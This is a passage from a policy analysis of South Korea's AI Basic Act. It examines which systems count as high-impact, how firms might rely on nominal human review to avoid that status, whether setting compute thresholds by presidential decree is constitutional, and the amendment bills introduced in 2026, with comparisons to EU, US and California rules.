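Refusing insurance closely resembles refusing a loan, and both Lee Geun-woo and Lee Kwang-wook mention insurance screening as something firms should check. It is less clear whether the Act covers how insurers set prices. A premium is an obligation, but so is the price of an airline ticket, and legislators can hardly have meant to cover every personalised price. A customer loses little if their quote is 5 per cent higher than a neighbour's, but a quote five times higher is in effect a refusal, and customers cannot go without compulsory car insurance. The EU avoids some of this doubt by including the pricing of life and health insurance in its list, though it leaves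 out car insurance.

Automated investing fits the wording least well. Hiring and lending are both decisions about a person, so a reader would expect other decisions covered by "such as" to be similar. A trading program evaluates shares rather than people. It may lose a client's retirement savings, which would matter at the second step, but a system has to pass both steps. A program that assesses how much risk a client can bear fits better because it evaluates a person.

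Promotion and dismissal change an employee's rights about as much as hiring does. Shifts and daily tasks usually do not, although an employer could use them to drive someone out. 안 reports that Jeon Jong-deok's bill would add work allocation and personnel management to the list, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt the present wording covers them. Even if these decisions clearly counted as high-impact, the employer might have no duties, because it could say, like the bank, that it provides nobody with AI.

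Kang wants the Act to specify its scope well enough for firms to predict whether it covers their systems, but does not want it to cover all of these systems. Kang says some firms are meanwhile considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact. That is sensible, because a firm that keeps basic records for a borderline system will have much less to do if the ministry later decides the system is high-impact.

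Some doubts are narrower and easier to resolve. The ministry's guidelines exclude AI that firms use as a research and development tool, but the FKI says drug companies cannot tell whether the exclusion covers software that searches for new medicines or predicts whether a compound is toxic. It wants the ministry to list toxicity prediction done before human trials as an example of AI that is not high-impact. The case for this is strong because later tests would normally catch a wrong prediction before any patient took the drug. The FKI also asks for a single office where firms could get the views of both the health ministry and the medicines regulator.

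### Real reviewers and nominal ones

Real human review generally keeps a system from being classified as high-impact, but Kang warns that the classification is still not easy. If a loan officer consults an AI score, for example, someone has to determine how much the score influenced the decision, and Kang wants clearer criteria for that.

The factor rewards real oversight, but it also rewards the appearance of oversight, which is much cheaper. Suppose that a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year. If an officer spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes:

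100,000 × 0.25 hours = 25,000 hours,

or about 14 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. An officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds needs only about 280 hours for all of them. On paper, a person has made every decision in both cases.

Lee Geun-woo is probably right that, legally, a signature alone will rarely exempt a system from the high-impact rules. But someone has to discover that the review was nominal, and the ministry is opening very few investigations. The applicant is unlikely to discover it either, because a bank that considers its system not high-impact has no duty under those rules to mention the AI.

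The high-impact duties include human oversight, so a firm that avoids high-impact status by having people genuinely review its system's decisions also avoids the duty to maintain that review. If the bank later cuts its 14 reviewers to two, its system may become high-impact without any change to the software. The Act requires the bank to assess whether the system is high-impact before offering the service, but the bank could easily fail to repeat that assessment after job cuts. The EU avoids this problem by making human oversight a duty for high-risk systems.

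The ministry could reduce the incentive without changing the Act. Its guidelines could make the factor depend on evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on a case, what they see besides the score, and how often they disagree with it. A low rate of disagreement would not prove much by itself, because the AI might be right. A better check would be to add deliberately wrong scores to the reviewers' work, outside live decisions, and count how many they catch. A firm whose reviewers missed nearly all of them could not honestly claim that people were making its decisions.

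The timing of human review also matters. At the same forum, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. If a person checks an agent's work only after it has finished, harm may already have happened, but approving every step would remove much of the agent's benefit. Jeong suggests deciding which actions need a person's approval beforehand and which the agent can take alone. The guidelines could apply the same idea to lending and hiring by counting only review that comes before the decision takes effect.

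### The revised guidelines and the grace period

The ministry has accepted that its criteria need work. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* that the ministry began revising the guidelines on confirming high-impact status and on operators' duties in September 2026. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish the new version by the end of June 2027, so the January 2026 guidelines still applied in early December 2026.

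According to Seoul Shinmun's second report, the revision is meant to make the criteria more specific, clarify what operators must do to manage risk and protect users, and reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. Those fields are useful places to start, but Kang's cases come from finance and employment. Whether the revision helps with those cases will depend on wording the ministry has yet to publish.

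Firms are also waiting for the final notice on high-impact duties. The FKI complained that the ministry had published a draft in March 2026 but had still not issued the final version by 29 October. The notice deals more with what operators of high-impact systems must do than with who counts as one, but a firm deciding whether to treat a borderline system as high-impact would want to know what duties it would be taking on.

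The ministry has responded to complaints about early confusion by saying that the grace period is meant to deal with it. Lee notes in a Stimson Center paper that the September 2025 draft already proposed such a period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. The ministry's response is reasonable as far as fines go, and the desk's 461 consultations should help officials see where the guidelines are unclear.

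The duties still apply during the grace period, so a firm must classify its systems now. Startup Alliance argued in its December report that postponing investigations and keeping fines low would not remove enough of the regulatory risk. The grace period also does not help a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly fails to inform during that time.

The timing could also cause trouble, because the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027, about when the ministry hopes to finish the guidelines. If publication slips to June and the ministry does not extend the grace period, firms could face five months of ordinary enforcement under criteria it has decided to clarify. The ministry could avoid this by promising not to fine anyone over high-impact status until firms have had a few months with the new text.

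### What guidance can settle and what it cannot

Better guidance could remove much of the doubt about particular products. The ministry could say that a toxicity model is a research tool, that a shift planner is normally not high-impact, or that review by someone who sees only a score does not count as meaningful human involvement. Publishing its Article 33 decisions would help even more, because firms could see how it weighs several factors together. Most of the 117 consultations were probably about everyday products like these, though the ministry has not published their contents.

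The Act's wording also creates doubt. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the *Electronic Times* that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" impact is. Because the phrase determines whether firms have duties at all, Sun argues that the government should clarify it by amending the Act or a binding decree, rather than leave it to a notice. But a more precise rule can be easier to avoid. If the law covered only premiums more than twice the average, an insurer could avoid it by charging 1.9 times the average. Some vagueness is also needed to cover uses that nobody thought of when the Act was written, which may include insurance pricing.

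The vagueness of "provide" is a more serious defect because it has no similar benefit. The ministry could write in its guidelines that a bank screening loans with its own AI is an operator, and most banks would probably comply. But a bank that disagreed could still dispute the definitions in court. An amendment could settle the matter by extending the high-impact duties to any business that uses AI to make significant decisions about its employees or people outside the business, whoever developed the software.

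## Whether thresholds should be left to presidential decree

The Act lets the president change the compute threshold or add an eleventh high-impact area by a decree that the ministry drafts. Bringing a bank's in-house lending software clearly under the high-impact duties would require a vote in the National Assembly.

| What the Act leaves open | Who decides | Guidance in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The level of compute that triggers the safety duties (Article 32) | The president, by decree | The measure is cumulative training compute |
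| Further high-impact areas (Article 2(4)) | The president, by decree | They must significantly affect life, physical safety and basic rights |
| Which defence and security AI is exempt (Article 4) | The president, by decree | Its purpose must be solely defence or security |
| How developers carry out the safety duties (Article 32) | The minister, by notice | The duties themselves, such as assessing and reducing risk |

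Notices can also affect who has duties. The draft safety notice specifies which operations count toward 10^26, and that alone could decide whether Article 32 applied to the model in the earlier example, which was trained partly on synthetic data. The July 2026 decree amendment also relies on notices in its public purchasing rules. These require government bodies to give AI products priority consideration, and Shin & Kim report that the minister can add products to the scheme by notice, to keep it flexible.

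### What the Constitution requires

Article 75 of the Korean Constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates, provided the Act defines their scope specifically. It also allows decrees necessary to enforce an Act. In *위임입법의 한계와 법령정비기준*, an article on the limits of delegated legislation, Kwon and Seo of Chungnam National University describe the requirement of a specific scope as an order to the legislature. The Assembly may leave details to the government, but not a whole subject.

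According to Kwon and Seo, the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court read a delegating clause together with the rest of the Act and ask whether anyone could foresee the outline of what the decree will contain. The Constitutional Court demands more detail where a decree can lead to criminal punishment or a tax, and less where the subject is technical and changes quickly.

The Assembly must also decide the most important matters itself, and these can include numbers. In 1999 the Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could not let the public broadcaster, KBS, set the television licence fee. In August 2024 the Court reviewed a climate law that required South Korea to cut emissions by at least 35 per cent by 2030 and left the exact figure to a decree, which set it at 40 per cent. The Court accepted that arrangement but ruled against the law for setting no quantitative targets for 2031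 to 2049.

Since a 2004 decision, the Court has allowed Acts to delegate to notices, but only on technical or minor matters and within a specific scope. A decree that passes a delegated power on to a minister must first set the outline of the rules itself.

### Whether each delegation passes

No court appears to have applied these tests to the AI Basic Act. The compute clause would probably pass them, though it is less specific than it could be. A reader of Article 32 can tell that the decree will name an amount of training compute, and that the amount should identify systems large enough to raise safety concerns, but not what the amount will be. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), published eight months before the president signed the decree, describes the amount only as "a certain standard".

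The Act's wording would have allowed a threshold of 10^23 operations or one 10,000 times higher, at 10^27. At the price per operation that xAI paid for Grok 4, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $100,000, so the lower threshold would have covered many start-ups. A firm could fairly complain that it could not tell from the Act whether it would have duties.

This vagueness is partly justified because training compute is a technical subject that changes fast, and because a developer that breaches Article 32 first receives an order, then at most a modest administrative fine. The licence fee case is also a poor comparison, since nearly every household paid that fee and the law let the broadcaster choose its own income. Even so, the Assembly could have set a range for the decree, as the climate law does, or said that the figure should follow the compute of the most advanced models.

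The power to add high-impact areas by decree is easier to justify. The Act gives a criterion and ten examples, so a reader can roughly predict which areas might be added. Workplace management, for instance, might be added because it resembles hiring and can affect privacy and equality. Adding video games would be much harder to defend.

Whether a rule can be left to a notice depends on its content. Rules for counting operations are technical, and the decree has already set the threshold they apply to. However, the draft safety notice also places every duty in Article 32 on a firm whose modification brings an AI into scope. That rule decides who must comply, which is hard to call technical or minor. The ministry would be safer putting it in the decree, and safer still if the Assembly put it in the Act.

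### Whether the decree goes beyond the Act

A decree can exceed a valid delegation. Article 32 delegates only the level of compute, but the decree also sets conditions on technology and effects. The ministry could argue that these conditions are a sensible way to define the standard, but a court might find that the Assembly chose compute as the only test.

Kwon and Seo suggest that, where an Act is unclear, officials preparing a decree could ask whether the government's reading is reasonable, a question taken from the American *Chevron* doctrine. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but the question is still a useful check. A threshold of 10^26 is easily a reasonable reading of Article 32. The extra conditions are more doubtful, though they serve the article's purpose of ensuring safety.

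No one is likely to test the decree's conditions in court. Korean courts can refuse to apply a decree that conflicts with its Act, but only in a case where the conflict matters. A developer has no reason to challenge conditions that might exempt it. A member of the public who fears an exempt model would struggle to bring a case, because the decree imposes nothing on them. Legal challenges are therefore more likely to come from firms that think a decree is too strict than from people who think it is too weak.

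In two of its complaints, as listed in the civil society groups' statement, the human rights commission wanted the ministry to use the decree to add high-impact areas and to delete the decree's exceptions to investigations. These positions are legally consistent because the Act delegates the power to add areas but, in the commission's view, does not delegate any power to create exceptions.

The commission's argument about investigations is weaker. DLA Piper describes Article 40 as empowering the minister to inspect, and a minister who may investigate may usually also decide not to. A list of cases that officials will normally decline could just be a published policy on how they use that discretion, which Article 75 allows as a matter of enforcing the Act. The list would become a problem if officials treated it as forbidding an investigation that the Act permits. Leaving the areas unchanged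 did not break the law either, since the Act lets the president add areas but does not require it.

### How fast the decree has moved

Supporters of delegation argue mainly that a decree can be changed faster than an Act. Training methods change within months, while amending an Act requires committee review and a full vote. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a growing view that debate on amending the Act should begin as soon as it takes effect, because its drafters wrote it before anyone fully understood how fast the technology was changing or how industries would use it. The government's manual for drafting legislation warns that laws are rigid because they stay in force until formally changed.

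The first decree was not quick:

| Step | Date | Days after promulgation of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Target for publishing a draft | End of June 2025 | 160 |
| First draft goes to the strategy committee | 8 September 2025 | 230 |
| Formal public comment opens | 12 November 2025 | 295 |
| President signs the decree | 21 January 2026 | 365 |

Preparing the draft took most of the year. Once formal comment opened, the ministry finished in only 70 days. Writing an entire first decree is also a much larger job than changing one number, so the year it took does not prove that later changes must be slow.

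The next amendment is a better test of speed. The ministry published it on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June, and the new text applied from 21 July, 61 days after publication. Changing the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 could presumably take about as long. But the ministry had known it would need these rules since January, when the government promulgated the amended Act, and it took another four months to prepare the draft.

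The July amendment changed neither the compute threshold nor the list of high-impact areas. It defined vulnerable groups, specified who could get help with the cost of AI services, and set up the scheme for public purchasing. It also covered state investment in start-ups and the requirements for AI research institutes. According to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*, the ministry's Kim Kyeong-man said the amendment would strengthen the legal basis for using AI and supporting the industry.

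The government has thus shown that it can amend the decree in two months, but not that it will do so to keep the threshold up to date. Leaving the threshold unchanged would be reasonable if it were still right, but the ministry has not published a review concluding that it is, even though the compute used to train leading models has been growing severalfold a year. The ministry's working group may still take up the question.

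The minister can issue notices without the president, so they should be the fastest rules to make. But the safety notice was still a draft in August 2026, and the notice on high-impact duties was unfinished in late October.

The Assembly has sometimes acted quickly. It passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the president had signed the first decree. The Korea Legislation Research Institute also lists an amending law dated 1 October 2025, which probably only made adjustments after a government reorganisation. But the December amendment mostly added support for AI, which few legislators oppose. A bill to lower the compute threshold would be more divisive, and the first general AI bills spent almost four years in the Assembly before they lapsed.

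### Expertise and influence

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, gives the best evidence that the Assembly lacks expertise. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, points out that the committee responsible for the Act also handles broadcasting, one of the most bitterly contested subjects in Korean politics. Of its 20 members, 11 were journalists and three had a background in science or technology. Park blames this lack of expertise for flaws in the Act, such as overlapping rules on AI-generated content.

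The ministry has more specialists than the legislature, but it has said that no model met the compute threshold, which is doubtful. This suggests that expertise helps little unless developers provide reliable figures.

A decree can receive more public consultation than an Act. Ministries must announce their own bills in advance and assess the effects of new regulation, but Park notes that they often avoid these steps by having legislators introduce the bills. According to Shin & Kim, an amendment to the decree goes through public comment, then regulatory and legal review, and then to the cabinet.

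The weakness is that the Assembly can object to a decree but cannot make the government change it. Ministries must send new decrees to the responsible Assembly committee, but if the Assembly says a decree conflicts with the Act it implements, the government only has to reply. In 2015 the president vetoed a bill that would have let the Assembly demand changes.

The commission's experience suggests that critics have more influence when they can persuade legislators than when a ministry is writing a decree. Early versions of the AI bill contained a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. The commission recommended deleting it in 2023, civil society groups campaigned against it, and Park reports that it was removed when the next Assembly reviewed the bills. The commission then made eight requests to the ministry about the decree, and none is known to have succeeded. The comparison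 is rough because some requests asked for more than others.

Industry has influence at both stages. According to Park, the government considered the views of large American technology firms carefully because of South Korea's alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and the country's need for the firms' technology. A threshold that officials can change in two months may also be easier to change under foreign pressure, though there is no evidence that this has happened to the compute figure.

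Park argues that the ministry favoured one general AI law partly to win authority over AI from other ministries, so closeness to industry may not fully explain its position. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of the telecommunications regulator, which had spent years extending its authority to internet services and platforms. Such a ministry might well prefer a law that covers the whole economy but requires little of firms, because it would gain authority without slowing the industry it promotes.

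Park's main charge is that the ministry used the decree and guidelines to change whom the law protects, without amending the Act. On the older understanding, a hospital that used AI on patients would have had duties toward them. In the ministry's version, the hospital can be a "user" that the developer must protect. Park partly blames the Act itself for protecting users in places where it should have protected affected persons.

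Park is not a neutral observer, having led the drafting of an amendment proposal that became the prototype for part of the government's AI plan. But the charge is consistent with the ministry's own guidelines, and it suggests that letting officials interpret "user" is riskier than letting them set thresholds. A new interpretation attracts less notice than a decree that changes 10^26 to another figure, and it may remove more people from the law's protection.

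### How others update their figures

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers in the AI Act. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can then block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes.

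This procedure does not guarantee that the figure will stay up to date. Ansari notes that the EU's law has no automatic formula for adjusting the figure, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission has less freedom than South Korea's president to change the list of high-risk uses. It can add uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but adding a new area would require legislation.

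President Biden's executive order allowed the quickest changes. It required the Commerce Department to update the technical criteria regularly, and Congress had no part in the process. Its weakness was that a later president could revoke the whole order, as President Trump did on taking office.

The Korean arrangement is harder to undo, because no president can repeal Article 32 by decree. But the Act sets no upper limit on the threshold. A president who disliked the safety duties could raise it to 10^30 operations, 10,000 times the present figure, and it would be years before any developer had to comply. A court might find that this defeated the Act's purpose, if someone were able to bring a case.

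California sets its threshold in law. Under SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

| Rule | Who can change the figure | The legislature's part | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | The president, by decree | Can comment, or amend the Act | None in Article 32 |
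| EU, Article 51 | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council can block the change | No automatic adjustment |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Commerce Department | None, short of passing a law | The department was to update its criteria regularly |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature | Makes the change itself | Every year |

South Korea could adopt California's yearly review and still leave the threshold in the decree. The ministry would have to publish its evidence for keeping or changing 10^26, which the Assembly could then question. A statutory range, as in the climate law, would also prevent a president from raising the threshold by decree until Article 32 covered no models. Neither change would slow updates to the threshold much.

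### Attempts to change the Act in 2026

According to Park, when the bill reached the judiciary committee in December 2024, the chair argued for passing it first and fixing any unfinished parts by amendment. The strategy committee took up that task in its national AI plan, finalized on 25 February 2026. In item 34, the strategy committee tells the ministry to take steps to amend the Act as well as the decree and guidelines.

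안 reports that on 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill to let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. Officials could act on a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which no decree under Article 32 allows. The argument about delegation would continue, because someone must still decide what makes a risk serious enough. If the bill left that decision to a decree, the Constitution's requirement that delegated powers have a specific scope would apply again.

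Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues took the opposite approach to high-impact areas. Their bill would add workplace management to the areas listed in the Act, and would also protect people who provide labour without being employees. The president could probably add the same area by decree, but the government has so far chosen not to, and the sponsors are asking the Assembly to act instead. A later change of decree also couldn't remove an area written into the Act.

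Neither bill appears to have passed by early December. On 7 August both were at an early stage, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists no amendment to the Act after January 2026.

The bills are part of a much larger increase in proposed AI legislation. Between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, legislators introduced 477 bills that mention AI, against 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. On 6 November the strategy committee responded with a framework for AI legislation, which *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) describes in detail. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or lower-level rules where possible, and avoid writing new laws. The Act excludes defence and national security, so the committee wants ministries to consider a separate law first in those areas. It also allows new laws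 where industry needs them quickly, as with AI data centres.

박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, lists predictability for businesses and an immediate response to harm among the framework's basic directions. 김 explains that, for businesses, the committee wants to clarify existing standards more than add duties. It would legislate quickly where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot easily handle.

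Jeon's bill follows the committee's preference for amending the Act, but it would add duties for firms. Its sponsors would have to show that workplace AI already threatens workers' rights in ways that labour and privacy law cannot address. Kim's bill could fit the provision on urgent dangers. The plan for a separate security law would not obviously replace Kim's bill, because the Act's exclusion covers only AI used solely for defence or security. A model that criminals use to attack a power grid may be an ordinary commercial product.

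Under the framework, amending a law and revising lower rules are equally acceptable, so it does not settle whether thresholds belong in the Act or the decree. The committee will monitor whether ministries follow the framework, but legislators can still introduce and pass any bill.
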